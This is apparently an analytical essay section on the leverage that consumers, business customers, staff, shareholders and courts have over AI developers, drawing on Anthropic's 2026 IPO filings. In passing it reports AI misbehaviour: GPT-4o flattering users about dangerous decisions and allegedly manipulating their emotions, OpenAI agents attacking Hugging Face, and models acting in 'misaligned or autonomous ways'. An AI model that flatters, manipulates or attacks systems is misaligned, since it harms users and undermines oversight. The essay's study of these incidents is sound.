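MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the market research firm Emarketer that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Google's Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. A consumer boycott of Claude would therefore have few users to recruit. Those users still matter financially to Anthropic, since a 15 per cent share of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $5 billion.

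OpenAI has many more users to lose, and they can leave in minutes. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, describes consumer retention as "behavioral rather than contractual", meaning that users stay from habit. The habit seems strong, because even the cancellations QuitGPT itself counted amounted to a tiny share of OpenAI's revenue.

Public opinion looks much better for campaigners than the cancellations do. In August 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and 9 per cent more excited than concerned, according to Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?*. The same article quotes a Reddit user who regularly uses three AI tools and "would welcome their destruction". Using the tools and wanting them gone can be consistent, because someone who quits alone loses a useful tool and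 changes nothing, whereas a law would apply to everyone. So worried users may affect AI developers more by voting than by cancelling.

### The users who got GPT-4o back

Users have made OpenAI reverse a decision about a model, but they wanted the return of an older model with a poor safety record. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users complained in a Reddit question session with Sam Altman that the new model was stupider. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The Chinese technology site ITHome calls this the only victory of the Keep4o campaign.

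OpenAI could give in easily because it still had the model and could withdraw it again. Altman promised only to watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep offering it.

Many of these users liked GPT-4o's warmth, and some treated it as a companion. But in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter people even about plainly dangerous decisions. Families began suing in August, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. In September, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model even though they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was a safety measure, and users petitioned against it.

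OpenAI kept the safety measure and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o's supporters replied that ChatGPT had been switching them to GPT-5 for months and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Their main petition has nearly 24,000 signatures, and about 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, or at least promise not to delete them, but OpenAI has not responded.

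The campaign won when many paying users complained at once about a product they had just lost. Safety campaigners rarely have that advantage, because users don't notice when a developer skips a test.

### Business customers

Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Anthropic would have to lose about nine million individual users paying $20 a month to lose as much revenue as it gets, on average, from one of these customers. But it has not named the five, so campaigners don't know which companies to contact.

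These customers may also be freer to leave than outsiders assumed. PitchBook, writing before Anthropic published its accounts, treated business revenue as safer because contracts protect it. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time. They pay for what they use, so they can move their work to another developer gradually and without announcing it, though they must rewrite and retest whatever they have built.

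Few customers seem to have wanted to leave Anthropic. For every $100 a group of customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after subtracting those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. During that year Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and disclosed security incidents involving its own models. Some buyers may have left over this, but the rest increased their spending enough to hide any such loss in the total.

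Large buyers appear to ask mainly about risks to themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, including disappointing models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and the way one model, Fable, retained customers' data. A bank has good reason to ask how long a supplier keeps its data, but it can't learn from the answer whether the supplier's next model might escape from a test environment.

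The clearest case of a large customer leaving a developer over safety is the Pentagon, which broke with Anthropic because the company insisted on restrictions the Pentagon considered excessive. No company seems to have publicly dropped a developer for having too few restrictions, and campaigners have hardly tried to make one do so. The petition at the University of Edinburgh calls for an OpenAI contract to end, but it is part of a boycott over politics and military work. The Midas Project pressed Cognition over Cognition's own safety policy and did not ask it to change suppliers. Nobody appears to have run an AI campaign like the one over old-growth timber, by getting buyers to refuse a developer's models until it meets a safety standard.

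Such a campaign might start with the cloud companies. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic made 48 per cent of its sales through cloud marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all resell Claude, roughly as Home Depot resold loggers' wood to the public. But Amazon and Google also each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), whereas Home Depot owned no part of Boise Cascade. They sell Anthropic computing power too, and acting against the company would damage their own investment.

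### Do campaigns work only on consumer brands?

Campaigns can work on firms that sell to other businesses as well as on consumer brands, although people who doubt that campaigns can move AI developers often argue otherwise. The caterers Aramark and Sodexo, which sell to universities and hospitals, promised to switch to cage-free eggs months before McDonald's did. Other examples are Boise Cascade, which sold timber to shops, and Amazon, which sold face matching to police forces.

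The claim is more convincing if limited to public boycotts. A firm that sells to businesses can ignore shoppers until its own customers start to care. Students can ask their university about the eggs in its canteen, but they are less likely to find out which company's model sorts its admissions forms. Even PIRG had to read a toy maker's privacy policy to learn whose AI was in the toy.

The table compares three typical buyers. It is a judgement based on how such firms work, not on a survey.

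| Buyer | Does the public see which AI it uses? | Cost of changing developer | Pressure most likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Rarely, since much of the use is in the back office | High, because it has to retest its systems and satisfy regulators | Warnings about liability and security |
| Retailer | Sometimes, for example in a shopping assistant | Moderate | Public criticism, since shoppers can go to a rival |
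| Software firm | Hardly ever, though its business customers may ask | Low if its product already runs on several models, high if it depends on the best one | Demands from its largest customers |

The retailer is the easiest target, but probably not the customer Anthropic would miss most. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of the company's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. If 100 well-known companies, each paying Anthropic $1 million a year, left together, it would lose about 0.15 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The departures would hurt more if they led the software firms' own customers to ask questions.

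There are plenty of household names to choose from, because more than half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year.

### Staff

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that pledge nearly seven years later, in February 2025, and its executives cited a global competition for leadership in AI. Staff could defend the pledge only by being ready to protest again, and companies had become quicker to punish protesters.

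On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the largest recent appeal from AI workers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down now.

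The signatories of the 2026 statement included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Google employees of 2018 wanted something their bosses didn't want to give, whereas this request went to Washington and some of the bosses signed it. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but it puts no pressure on their employers and even supports the employers' argument that nobody can slow down alone.

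Staff could put much more pressure on AI developers if they chose to. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over 12 months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. This is only an average, but losing a few dozen senior researchers would probably worry the company more than losing thousands of subscribers. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Each engineer now directs far more work than before, so a resignation does more harm, but a threat to resign will matter less if the company eventually needs fewer engineers.

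The stock-market listing also let employees sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day, and people who have just become rich can afford to resign on principle. But most of their wealth is still in shares, whose price would fall if their protest hurt the company.

### Investors

Until 2026 most people could not buy shares in the specialist AI developers. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic broke that record in November with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for ordinary investors. Campaigners can therefore easily become shareholders.

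Campaigning shareholders have little chance of winning a vote, though. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can choose a majority of the directors. If 60 per cent of the other votes went to a resolution on safety and the founders opposed it, the resolution would get 30 per cent. Meta's and Google's founders have similar control. Amazon's founder does not, but the milder of the two 2019 proposals on facial recognition there still won only 28 per cent.

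A failed shareholder vote can still embarrass a company into talks, but Fioretti and colleagues found that campaigns had less effect where one shareholder dominates. In Anthropic's case, the seven founders' control also protects the company from investors who want it to spend less on safety. Anthropic says it needs to keep control in few hands to reduce AI's risks, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, though how reassuring that is depends on how far one trusts the founders.

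Listing on a stock exchange forces a company to disclose more. Anthropic's prospectus has 88 risk factors, and the first is that its models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Campaigners can now quote this warning against the company. The warning also protects Anthropic, because investors will find it harder to claim later that they weren't told.

### Why developers can hold out

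Slowing down would be expensive for Anthropic. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, or about $5.8 billion a month. It must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers. A pause in training would cost less than a pause in sales, because the company could use the idle chips to serve customers. It can evidently afford short delays, since it has already postponed training one powerful model over security concerns. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. On that reading, a demand to abandon the plan would threaten the whole business.

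Even enforcing existing rules can be expensive. PIRG wants developers to vet their customers, and Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. On nine months' revenue, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these customers were probably other AI companies copying Claude, and Anthropic might be glad to lose them.

American developers say that if they stop, Chinese companies will overtake them. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also wrote that he wanted to widen America's lead, and the state-run China Daily objected that a global safety framework "that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. An NGO in San Francisco or London has little leverage over a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou. It can press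 local developers to improve their safety reports without solving this problem, but it can't avoid the problem if it demands a long pause.

**Open-weight models.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot recall it. A customer who faces a campaign over one supplier can switch to such a model and no longer depend on any supplier. The supporters of GPT-4o were asking for this freedom. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could no longer have redirected sensitive conversations to a safer model.

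**Government contracts.** A government can punish a developer for being too cautious, as happened when Anthropic lost its Pentagon work. It can also restrict releases. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill will be reluctant to give an NGO anything those officials dislike.

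**Outsiders cannot check whether AI developers have met some demands.** If a company delays a model, outsiders can't tell whether it was being careful or the model wasn't ready. They also can't tell whether it skipped a test. Auditors can look for cages in a barn, but they can't check an AI developer's work unless it gives them access.

### The lawsuit against slowing down together

If no company will slow down alone, campaigners might ask all of them to slow down together. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete, makes this difficult. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

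According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September. That day, Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They cite as earlier evidence the July staff statement, which refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

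The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They think AI can be harmful, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it "could kill us all" if these companies decide through private deals how safe it should be.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives praising an idea in public may not amount to one. They must also show that subscribers lost something, which is hard if no company has yet slowed down because of the alleged agreement. But good intentions would not necessarily protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety.

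Amodei anticipated this problem and used his essay to ask the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence. President Trump has called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", so a waiver looks unlikely for now. Even if the suit fails, a developer that never wanted to slow down can cite it as a reason not to. Campaigners can avoid the problem by asking each company for its own safeguards, or by asking legislators to pass rules that bind every company.

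### Promises made after the 2026 incidents

The Hugging Face attack and the incidents that other developers then disclosed led to new promises within about two months. Anthropic agreed to accept embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside the company. Mowshowitz notes that it will do this even if other developers don't, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. At its listing in November, Amodei sounded more willing to slow down, saying that Anthropic would pace its own work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible, because a company can wait until it trusts its own model without slowing down for the sake of the industry, though Anthropic itself decides when it has that confidence.

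On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's companies signed an accord at the White House. Alaska Native News describes its four layers:

- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- internal teams to check that the safeguards work;
- outside auditors;
- an independent committee of the board that hears about problems and how the company fixed them.

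Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

The table sets these promises beside some that followed NGO campaigns.

| Promise or concession | What probably prompted it | Can outsiders check it? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google named its outside testers (2025) | PauseAI's letter | Partly, by asking the testers | None |
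| Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy (by 2026) | Possibly the AI Safety Index | Yes | None |
| OpenAI's safety terms (2025) | Two attorneys general, with campaigners' advice | Partly | Binding |
| Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators (2026) | The 2026 incidents | Only if the evaluators can publish what they find | Apparently none |
| White House accord (2026) | The incidents, and bills in Congress | Only if the auditors can publish what they find | None |

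The accord covers more companies and more of their work than anything NGOs have won from AI developers without the help of a state. It even includes xAI, which got an F in the July 2026 Index. As with Amazon's moratorium in June 2020, the companies acted within weeks of a shock, after years of campaigning had failed. Watchdogs had been asking for outside checks long before the attack, which may have made auditors an obvious thing for the companies to offer. But European rules already called for outside evaluation, so the idea didn't come only from NGOs.

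The accord's timing also fits Egorov and Harstad's model of companies that regulate themselves to avoid stricter rules. Some members of Congress were proposing mandatory safeguards, while Trump and the Speaker of the House preferred voluntary ones. The accord helps the companies argue for voluntary safeguards. Campaigners who welcome it without asking for a law could end up with weaker protection than they might otherwise have had.

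### The decision rule for a developer and a customer

The decision rule given earlier compares the expected damage from a campaign (pD) with the cost of complying (C) and the expected penalty for breaking a promise (qR).

Suppose that campaigners ask a developer to hold back its next model for three months while outsiders test it. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a delay postponed similar growth by one quarter, C would be about $5.4 billion. This estimate is crude because not all growth comes from new models. Let D be the loss of one very large customer for a year, about $2.2 billion, and suppose the campaign has a one in ten chance of causing it. The other figures in the table are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

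| Company and demand | C | pD | qR | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: delay a model, with weak checks | 5,400 | 220 | 100 | Signs, then breaks its word |
| Developer: delay a model, with evaluators inside | 5,400 | 220 | 900 | Refuses |
| Developer: publish test results on launch day | 5 | 10 | 20 | Signs and keeps its word |
| Retailer: buy only from developers that allow outside testing, when a good one does | 3 | 10 | 6 | Signs and keeps its word |
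| Retailer: the same demand, when no good developer does | 50 | 10 | 6 | Signs, then breaks its word |

The developer would actually delay the model only if both pD and qR exceeded $5.4 billion. No NGO has made a threat that large on its own, though an attorney general or a court might. An NGO could, however, get a developer to publish safety reports promptly, and Google's reporting did improve after PauseAI and others complained.

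A retailer's response to a campaign depends on whether it has a suitable alternative to its current AI developer. If it does, it only has to pay for the switch, but otherwise it would have to give up a useful tool, so it signs the pledge and hopes nobody checks whether it complies. Egg campaigners could ask supermarkets to switch because some farmers already ran cage-free barns. Campaigners who want companies to buy safer AI will first need at least one competitive developer that meets their standard.
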